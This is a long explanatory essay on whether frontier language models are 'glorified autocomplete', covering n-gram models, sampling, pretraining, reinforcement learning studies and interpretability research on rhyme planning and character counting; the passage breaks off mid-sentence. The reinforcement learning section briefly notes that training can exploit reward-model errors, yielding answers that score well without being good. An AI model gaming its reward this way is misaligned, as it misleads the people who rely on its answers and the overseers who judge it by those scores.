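# Are frontier language models "glorified autocomplete"?

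## What does the phrase "glorified autocomplete" claim?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. These models run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write essays and software, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Many people call them "glorified autocomplete", meaning a bigger version of the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word. The description is partly right, and the correct part is easy to state exactly. The conclusions people draw from it are harder to judge, because they depend on which features of the phone keyboard the large models share.

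### Autocomplete on a phone

For years the typical phone keyboard predicted the next word by counting. The simplest counting method is the bigram model, which keeps a table of how often each word followed another in some body of text. Here is part of such a table, with invented counts.

| Previous word | then "blue" | then "sea" | then "berry" | then "sky" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
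| sweet | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| blue | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

To get a probability, divide a count by the total for its row:

P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word, next word) / count(previous word)

So after "blue", "sea" has probability 5/10, "sky" 3/10 and "berry" 2/10, and the keyboard offers them in that order. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a real table calculated the same way, from 9,332 questions people asked a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is 0.33.

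The table has one row for "blue" and no record of the words before it, so a bigram model makes the same suggestions after "the deep blue" as after "a sweet blue". This example, which the invented counts are based on, comes from *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (Desai and Riedl, 2024). A trigram model looks at the last two words and can tell these phrases apart, but its table is much larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a bigram table has 2.5 billion cells and a trigram table has 125 trillion.

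Longer tables (the general name is n-gram, for a run of n words) only reduce the problem a little. Jurafsky, in *Language Modeling*, gives the example of a sentence that starts with "The computer" and ends with "on the fifth floor crashed". In between, the speaker mentions having just put the computer into a machine room. A 5-gram model has to predict "crashed" from the four words before it, "on the fifth floor", which do little to suggest it. The word that makes "crashed" likely is "computer", fourteen words earlier, and the model has no access to it.

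A second problem with longer runs is that most of them never occur in the text. Jurafsky and Martin built n-gram models from the works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words, and had each one generate sentences. The bigram model's sentences stop making sense after a few words. The 4-gram model's sentences read well because they are partly copied from Shakespeare. After "It cannot be", the counts allow only six continuations, and one of the model's sentences, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. These counting models write fluently only when they use enough of the preceding words to end up copying, so anyone who has this kind of program in mind will reasonably suspect a fluent one of copying.

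Practical limits on phones kept the tables small. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's keyboard software, which had to respond to a key press within about 20 milliseconds and fit its language model into 5 to 10 megabytes. Such keyboards typically used short n-grams over a limited vocabulary, for example 64,000 words. When the user finishes a word, the software finds the longest run of recent words it has counts for and lists the most likely next words, falling back on shorter runs if needed.

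Phone autocomplete has since changed too. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes the next-word model in Google's Gboard app, a small neural network with a dictionary of 9,502 words and no count table. So "autocomplete" names a task, predicting what comes next, and even on phones engineers have done it in two quite different ways, with count tables and with neural networks.

### How a large language model produces text

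The large models do the same task. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to possible next words given the words so far. A bigram table and the model behind ChatGPT both fit that definition. They differ in the units they use, how they arrive at the probabilities and how much text they can take into account.

Language models predict text in units called tokens. A token is often a whole English word with its leading space, but it can also be part of a word. The German word "Energieinhalt" ("energy content"), for example, splits into three tokens. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far.

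A neural network computes those probabilities from a fixed set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted to improve the predictions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, a small fraction of the 125 trillion cells in the trigram table above, yet it can use thousands of words of context where the trigram uses two. It therefore cannot be storing a separate cell for each possible context.

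Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only four tokens have any chance of coming next, with these made-up probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| boiling | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| on | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| empty | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| hot | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

The model's work for this step ends with that table. A separate, much simpler procedure called sampling then picks a token. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose share of that range contains the number. If the number is 0.62, the token is "on", even though "boiling" was more likely.

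The program adds "on" to the text and runs the model again on "The kettle is on". The new probabilities might be 0.75 for "the", 0.10 for "again", 0.10 for a full stop and 0.05 for "fire". A draw of 0.40 gives "the". The text is now "The kettle is on the", and the loop continues until the model produces an end token or the program stops it. If the first draw had been 0.20, the text would have read "The kettle is boiling", and the second set of probabilities would have been quite different. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones, and the basic loop has no step for changing it.

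Developers can adjust the draw. University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, covers the usual options. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Nucleus sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens, up to a chosen total; with a total of 0.9 it would drop "hot" from the first table and keep the rest. Temperature, written T, reshapes the whole distribution. If s(w) is the network's raw score for token w, then

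P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. The table above is the case T = 1. At T = 0.5 "boiling" rises from 0.50 to about 0.68 and "hot" falls below 0.01. Above 1 the differences shrink and the text becomes more varied. The random draw is one reason why the same question, put twice, can get two different answers.

The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at one time. Jurafsky and Martin put typical windows at tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more. "The computer" and "crashed" fit easily, and so does a whole novel. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless another program puts it back in.

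A model can answer a question by continuing a text. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". In the text on which developers train models, answers tend to follow questions laid out like this, so "Charles" is a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" is even more likely. The user's question is rarely the whole input. Companies put a system prompt before it, a set of instructions that users normally do not see, and the model continues from both in the same way.

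### Where the phrase comes from

People studied word prediction before any computer could do it well. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, studied how well people guess the next piece of a text from what came before, with his wife, Betty, as the test subject. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a review of two recent books on AI, traces today's chatbots to that experiment. Desai and Riedl write that researchers turned seriously to statistics in the late 1980s and the 1990s because programs built on hand-written grammar rules kept failing on the way people really talk. For a long time after that, a language model was usually something like the count table above, and "autocomplete" would have accurately described one of its uses.

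The dismissive sense came with large neural models. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Its title gave critics their best-known image of a system that produces plausible language, partly at random, without understanding it. By 2023 bloggers were using a cruder version, as in The Cleverest's *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023).

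The view also has careful defenders. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025), a paper for economists, lists "glorified autocomplete engines" among the descriptions people use, and Askitas then argues for something close to it. He compares language models to the autoregressive models economists use for forecasting, which predict the next value in a series from earlier values. He also answers the objection that language models write sentences nobody has written before. On this view, such sentences are not evidence of new ideas, because a fitted forecasting model also produces numbers it has never observed, and those numbers still lie near the line it has fitted.

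Tyler Austin Harper gave the popular case in full in "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works", a June 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*. His central claim, quoted in the blog post *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*, is that the models write "by making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. He concludes from this that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that people who see a mind in them are seeing mimicry.

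Kelsey Piper attacked the essay in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She objects that predicting text is only the first stage of training, and that companies then train the models further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. A reader replied under her article that Harper was right: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." The reader argued that further training shifts the probabilities, but the model still predicts tokens. Piper is talking about what companies train the models to do, while the reader is talking mostly about the form of the output. Both could be correct, but that would not settle whether Harper's conclusion is correct.

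### Five claims in one phrase

*Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general complaint that "just autocomplete" has some truth in it and smuggles in other claims that are false or at least not obvious. Pulled apart, the phrase holds at least five:

1. The model produces its output one token at a time.
2. Developers trained it only to imitate existing text.
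3. Inside it there are only surface statistics about which words go with which.
4. Therefore it cannot understand or reason.
5. What impresses people in products that act on a computer is the software around the model.

The first three claims are plainly true of the bigram table, except that it uses words instead of tokens, and hardly anyone would dispute the fourth. The comparison is persuasive because a reader who accepts that a chatbot is autocomplete has accepted the rest without hearing an argument for any of it. But so far, the large models have been shown to share only the task and the loop with the table. Each of the five claims needs its own evidence, and the sections below test them in turn.

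Nearly all the models in wide use produce output one token at a time, and Piper's critics are right to insist on this. The claim that developers trained a model only to imitate text is about what companies do, and its truth depends largely on whether they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of for matching a text.

The claim about surface statistics concerns what happens inside the network, so neither the loop nor the training code can settle it. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* argues that people understand these systems perfectly well, since the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of code and the big companies' models differ only in scale and efficiency. Those 200 lines specify how to train and run a network, but not what its parameters will compute after training, which is the point in dispute. The word "surface" can also mislead,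 because even simple word statistics can reflect facts about the world. In the Berkeley restaurant table, "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does, which reflects what the guide's users wanted to eat.

Harper's conclusion about understanding depends on the inference he marks with "therefore". In his central sentence, he assumes that a system cannot both guess the next word and think, and he needs an argument for that assumption.

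The claim about surrounding software has no counterpart on a phone keyboard. People usually make it in reply to demonstrations like one of Piper's. She was modifying a video game with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the game crashed. She typed that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. Claude Code found the picture, read the message and changed the code, and the game then worked. A model that only turns text and images into tokens cannot open a file, so other software must have done that.

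That software around the model is the harness. It selects what goes into the model's context window, carries out the actions the model requests and determines when to stop. A model together with a harness that lets it act over several steps is an agent. Because the harness affects the result, it is useful to distinguish capability from performance. Capability is what a model can do with the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its best, while performance is what it does in one given setup. Piper's repaired game and a bad answer in a free chat window are both observations of performance, and neither alone is enough to determine how much to credit or blame the model.

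## Is a deployed model still trained to predict the next token?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and "autocomplete" describes that well. In later stages, it is trained to produce good answers, often without a text to match. Every well-known chatbot has been through these later stages. It is harder to say how much they add, and researchers published results on both sides in 2025 and 2026.

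### Pretraining

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Boris the Brave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a 2026 blog post, shows how a sentence becomes training data. "The cat sat on the mat" turns into a series of pairs: "The" followed by "cat", "The cat" followed by "sat", and so on. The model receives the first half of each pair and gives a probability for every token that could follow. The training program then looks up the token that does follow and computes a penalty, called the loss:

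loss = −ln P(actual next token | text so far)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the loss is measured in nats. If the model gave "sat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 1. The program changes the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely, and it does this tens of trillions of times.

The formula does not account for whether the text is true. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, followed by a common wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61 nats, when the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. A base model that repeats a popular mistake can therefore be predicting its training text well.

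### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning usually comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model on them. The loss is the same as before, although people often describe this as the point where text prediction ends. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as the sum of −ln P over the tokens of the supplied answer. The model learns to answer because the training text has changed, and an answer now always follows an instruction. A variant called distillation uses answers written by a stronger model.

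So anyone who insists that an instruction-tuned model is still a next-token predictor is right about its training as well as its output.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or program scores the whole answer, and training makes everything in it more or less likely according to the score. There is no reference text to supply a "true next token". In the basic formula that Morris and colleagues give, the adjustment for every token is multiplied by the same number, the reward for the complete answer, so a "the" in a correct proof gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

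The score can come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method suits qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone. But the reward model only approximates human preferences, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that training can exploit its errors, producing answers that score well without being good.

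In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score the model's output by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the code against a set of tests. It returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this automatic scoring as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

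A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an adjustment of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every adjustment is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

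Boris the Brave concludes that after this training there is "no meaningful sense" in which the model is trying to predict a token. That is a fair description of the reward, but it leaves out that the training starts with a model that already assigns a probability to every possible answer.

### A worked example

Take the question with the popular wrong answer. The base model gives the wrong answer 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence, and here the penalty has a weight of 0.5. If p is the new probability of the right answer, training tries to maximise

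p − 0.5 × [p ln(p/0.3) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.7)]

| Probability of the right answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no change) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.76 (the optimum) | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Multiplying each answer's old probability by exp(reward/0.5), then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the optimum directly. The right answer gets 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and the wrong one 0.7 × 1 = 0.70, so the right answer's new probability is 2.22/2.92 = 0.76.

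This result supports the claim that a deployed model is no longer a text predictor. The text still contains the wrong answer 70% of the time, but the model now gives that answer a probability of 24%. The model's average loss on the text has risen from 0.61 to 1.08 nats, so it has become worse by the standard of pretraining.

It also supports their opponents, because the reward only multiplied a probability that the base model already had. If the right answer had started with a probability of 0.001, the same training would have raised it to about 0.007, and a probability of zero would have stayed at zero. Even without the penalty, the model learns only from answers it produces, and it would almost never produce an answer with a probability of one in a million.

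The example treats an answer as a single unit, but real answers have many steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step but almost never produced the whole solution, so the change can be described as either reweighting or a new ability. Much of the research dispute is about cases like this.

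### Piper's demonstration and the reply

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, attributes "almost all of the intelligent behavior" people see to the work done after the next-token predictor is built. To demonstrate this, she installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history (deployed models also hallucinate). When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and wrote about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Claude, given a similar request, wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

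The demonstration shows that a base model and a deployed one respond very differently to the same words. It can't show where the deployed model's abilities came from, because it compares a small, old base model with a large, recent finished one. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. A better comparison tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base version got 34.5% right at the first attempt, with no worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning it got 74.4%. The training more than doubled the score, but the base model could already solve a third of the problems, which makes it much more capable than Piper's GPT-2.

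Piper also points out that a chatbot will write deliberately surprising text if asked. A program that can only produce likely text can still do this, because surprising words become likely once the input includes a request for them. Her example counts against the idea that the model copies the most common continuation, but not against the claim that it assigns probabilities to tokens.

The reader who defended the autocomplete view under her article made the stronger point that the base model already holds nearly all the information in the finished model. Experiments can test this claim, even though the wider debate is partly about understanding.

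Morris and colleagues come close to testing it directly. They froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain. The headline result, a rise from 76% to 91% on grade-school word problems, is less secure, since the paper's results table puts the starting score at 88.2%. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per answer, so there was little information to store. The result is less general than it looks because the model had already been through instruction tuning and, as Morris and colleagues note, Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

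*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found something similar in the output. The team compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter base model with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. When the team inserted a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers as it wrote them, the accuracy gain from training returned. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gain. At the changed positions, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

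This last pattern depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a variant of reinforcement learning that often makes a token the top choice when the base model had given it a probability below 0.001. On 30 hard problems, this variant did so more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

The reader is probably right that the later training adds little information, but that information can have a large effect. A few bits in the right places can determine whether a model solves a problem once in ten attempts or nearly every time, and a person who asks a question only once will notice the difference.

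### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or surface them?

Yue and colleagues designed their study to answer this. They let a model attempt each problem k times and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should still be ahead after many attempts. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B on a held-out set of hard competition problems:

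| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given enough attempts at each problem, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it. With more training, the first-attempt score rose, but the number of problems the model could solve in many attempts fell. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 with enough attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results on code and visual problems were similar.

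The worked example above shows the same pattern. The gap between a 30% and a 76% chance of a right answer is large for one attempt, but over ten attempts the chances of at least one right answer rise to 97% and nearly 100%.

With 256 attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind the base model's right answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Guesswork is also very unlikely to produce code that passes every test. But pass@k measures what a model can solve in k attempts, which can be far from what it is useful for, because someone with 256 answers still has to find the right one.

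In the same tests, a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each was allowed. This is awkward for both sides of the debate, because the method that clearly extended the range of problems the model could solve was training it with the ordinary next-token loss to imitate text from a better problem-solver. So even if deployed models were trained only to imitate text, that would not mean they couldn't gain new abilities.

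Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reproduced the negative result and offered a remedy. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the rate of success within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They attribute this to the all-wrong groups described above, which leave a model nothing to learn from on problems just beyond its reach. So before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit. This put new solutions within the model's reach, which reinforcement learning then made more reliable. Success within 256 attempts rose to 9.8 points above the base models.

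### When the pieces are there but the solution is not

Other experiments ask whether a model that can do each step of a task can learn from rewards alone to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 47215 becomes 72154. G adds three to the first digit and drops any ten, so 72154 becomes 02154. Qu gave small models different amounts of practice and then the same reinforcement learning on problems that mix the two. For Qwen3-1.7B, the first-attempt scores on mixed problems were:

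| Practice before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model in the second row performed both operations perfectly but did not improve, because it never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Another small model, Gemma-3-1B, had the same practice and also started at zero on the test problems, but it rose to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes seem to have been enough for it to start learning.

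Two more studies fit this picture. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems of three to five parts if they had already seen two-part problems. Models that had not seen two-part problems did not improve, although they had the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that rewarding single steps helped little or not at all with tasks that switch between skills, while rewarding the mixed tasks clearly helped. A 2025 result conflicts with these findings, as *Select and Improve* acknowledges. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning produced the combination. One possible explanation, suggested by Gemma's six problems, is that a model that appears never to combine its skills may occasionally do so.

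The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for shortening strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long string to one letter, and reinforcement learning rewarded only correctly formatted answers that ended in the right letter. The output limit was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts because it had begun to merge rules, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a". Its pretraining data contained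 no such merged steps.

They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, again within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved them even in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required.

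These problems were hard because of the output limit, so the starting models might have reached many of the answers slowly if allowed longer outputs. Training added a shorter method. The method was valid and the model reused it on new problems, so it would be a stretch to call it a more frequent version of an old answer. It did depend on pretraining. When the pretraining data contained the same share of shortening steps but fewer of them in a row, the merged steps mostly did not appear.

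Qu concludes that there is no general answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, because it depends on what the base model can already do with the task. This explains more of the results than a simple yes or no. Where the base model already produces complete solutions fairly often, training mostly makes them reliable. Where complete solutions are rare but the model can do the individual steps, training can combine those steps into solutions the base model almost never produced. If the model can't do a necessary step, rewards alone usually achieve nothing.

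It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gives today's products new skills or mostly sharpens existing ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied models that type commands into a computer, which is closer to commercial use than letter puzzles are. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning stayed rare afterwards, and the training mainly changed how the models chose and combined skills. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) argues that many beliefs about reinforcement learning come from the usual order of training. According to Qu's summary, applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model could raise its success rate both on a single attempt and over many attempts, while the usual order, with instruction tuning first, mostly sharpened existing skills.

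All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the base versions of their current models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would take a model beyond the abilities of its base version. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite one project, ProRL, which reports that it did for some problems.

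## What happens inside a model when it chooses a token?

The third claim implied by "glorified autocomplete" is that a model contains only surface statistics about which words go together. To test this, researchers have to examine the numbers the network computes between receiving the text and giving its probabilities. If the claim is true, those numbers should represent little more than which words are present and what tends to follow them. Otherwise, some of them should represent things that are not in the text, such as the rhyme for a line the model has not yet written, and changing them should change the output to match. Researchers have found a fair number of such representations, although they can explain only a small part of what any large model does.

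### How researchers look inside

The models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. At each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the other layers process the information at each token separately. Before the first layer, the activation represents little more than the token itself. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns it into the raw scores that become next-token probabilities.

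In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues published an early study of what a model's intermediate layers represent. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in written records of Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, and the probes were nearly always right. When they edited the activations to represent a flipped disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues confirmed the result in 2023 with simpler probes, which worked once the researchers labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Later analyses suggested, however, that the model tracks the board with many narrow rules rather than one general procedure.

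Editing the activations was essential, because a probe can find information that a model holds but never uses.

Language models are harder to study because nobody has a list of squares to look for, and a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, but has 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how the active ones raise or lower one another's activity on the way to an output. To test these traces, they suppressed or activated the same features in the original model and checked whether the output changed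 as predicted.

Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". When they traced its computation, they found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on the model's representation of Texas, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside these two steps, so simple association contributed to the answer too.

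### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise most of the line and find a rhyme only at the last word.

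When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one changed too, since "like a" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. When they added "green" after a first line about moonlight, the second line ended in "the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, this kind of change had no effect at any token other than the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, though the line sometimes made little sense, as when a bot "tried to be helpful and green".

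The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tool missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted this finding with the view that models are sophisticated autocomplete machines. The finding is evidence against the idea that a model only looks backwards, but it is consistent with next-token training. People who write rhyming verse often have the end of the line in mind, so a model that anticipates the end will be better at predicting the middle.

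The evidence so far comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduces measurements of planning that anyone can repeat on open models. It divides planning into two parts, neither of which requires anything like a conscious intention. In forward planning, the activations at an early token represent a later goal, such as a rhyme. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between.

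Their method needs no replacement model. To steer a couplet from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

They added this vector at a single token and let the model write the second line as usual. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 20 test lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and generating 50 completions per line. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural rhyme had without steering. It appeared much less often than that only in the models that were worst at rhyming to begin with.

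To test backward planning, researchers took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the whole first line. The model then had to supply a last word with no sign that it was completing a couplet. In all the models, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance would predict, so the wording of the line had been leading towards it. The same approach worked on questions with one-word answers, where steering the model at the question mark from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before it reached the noun.

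In one model, Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, the small units that copy information between tokens. One couplet could continue with "every trick" or "sun and rain". Without steering, "every" had a raw score 2.6 points higher than "sun", but steering put "sun" ahead by 5.48. When they ran the model without steering but copied in the steered activations of just those two heads, "sun" led by 4.61. The heads therefore accounted for (4.61 + 2.6)/(5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the change. The figures for three other couplets ranged from 59% to 93%.

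Steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The location matters because steering at the last word might change only which sound the model has to match, without affecting any stored choice of rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui similarly found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when writing. So there is broad evidence that models choose words to suit a later rhyme, but evidence that they already hold a rhyme at the line break, as in Claude, comes from only a few models.

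### Counting characters

Anthropic researchers also studied a task that is purely next-token prediction. Text in old documents and computer code often has a fixed line width, and a model that continues such text must predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Suppose the line width is 30 characters and the current line reads "The kettle is on the stove", which is 26 characters. The word "and" fits exactly, since it takes four more with its space, but "beside" takes seven, so a line break has to come first. To place line breaks correctly, the model needs the line width, the number of characters used so far and the length of the next word. None of these is in its input. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it must have learned how long each token is.

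Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up token lengths and represents the running count as a position along a curve in the space of its activations. Individual features respond to particular stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then twist such curves to help calculate the prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* informally explains the curve. A separate direction for each count up to 100 would use too much of the network's space, while a single straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. A curve winding through about six dimensions is a compromise, and the network can compare two such curves by rotating one of them. The post uses the study to distinguish the task a developer sets, in this case predicting a token, from the mechanism that training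 produces, which here was geometric.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same behaviour in open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They report that model size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks. A model may or may not acquire this kind of counting, and its design and training data also matter.

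### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a cheaper way to read activations and used it on larger models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For an activation in a middle layer, it estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if that activation were slightly stronger. The estimate comes from an average over 1,000 texts:

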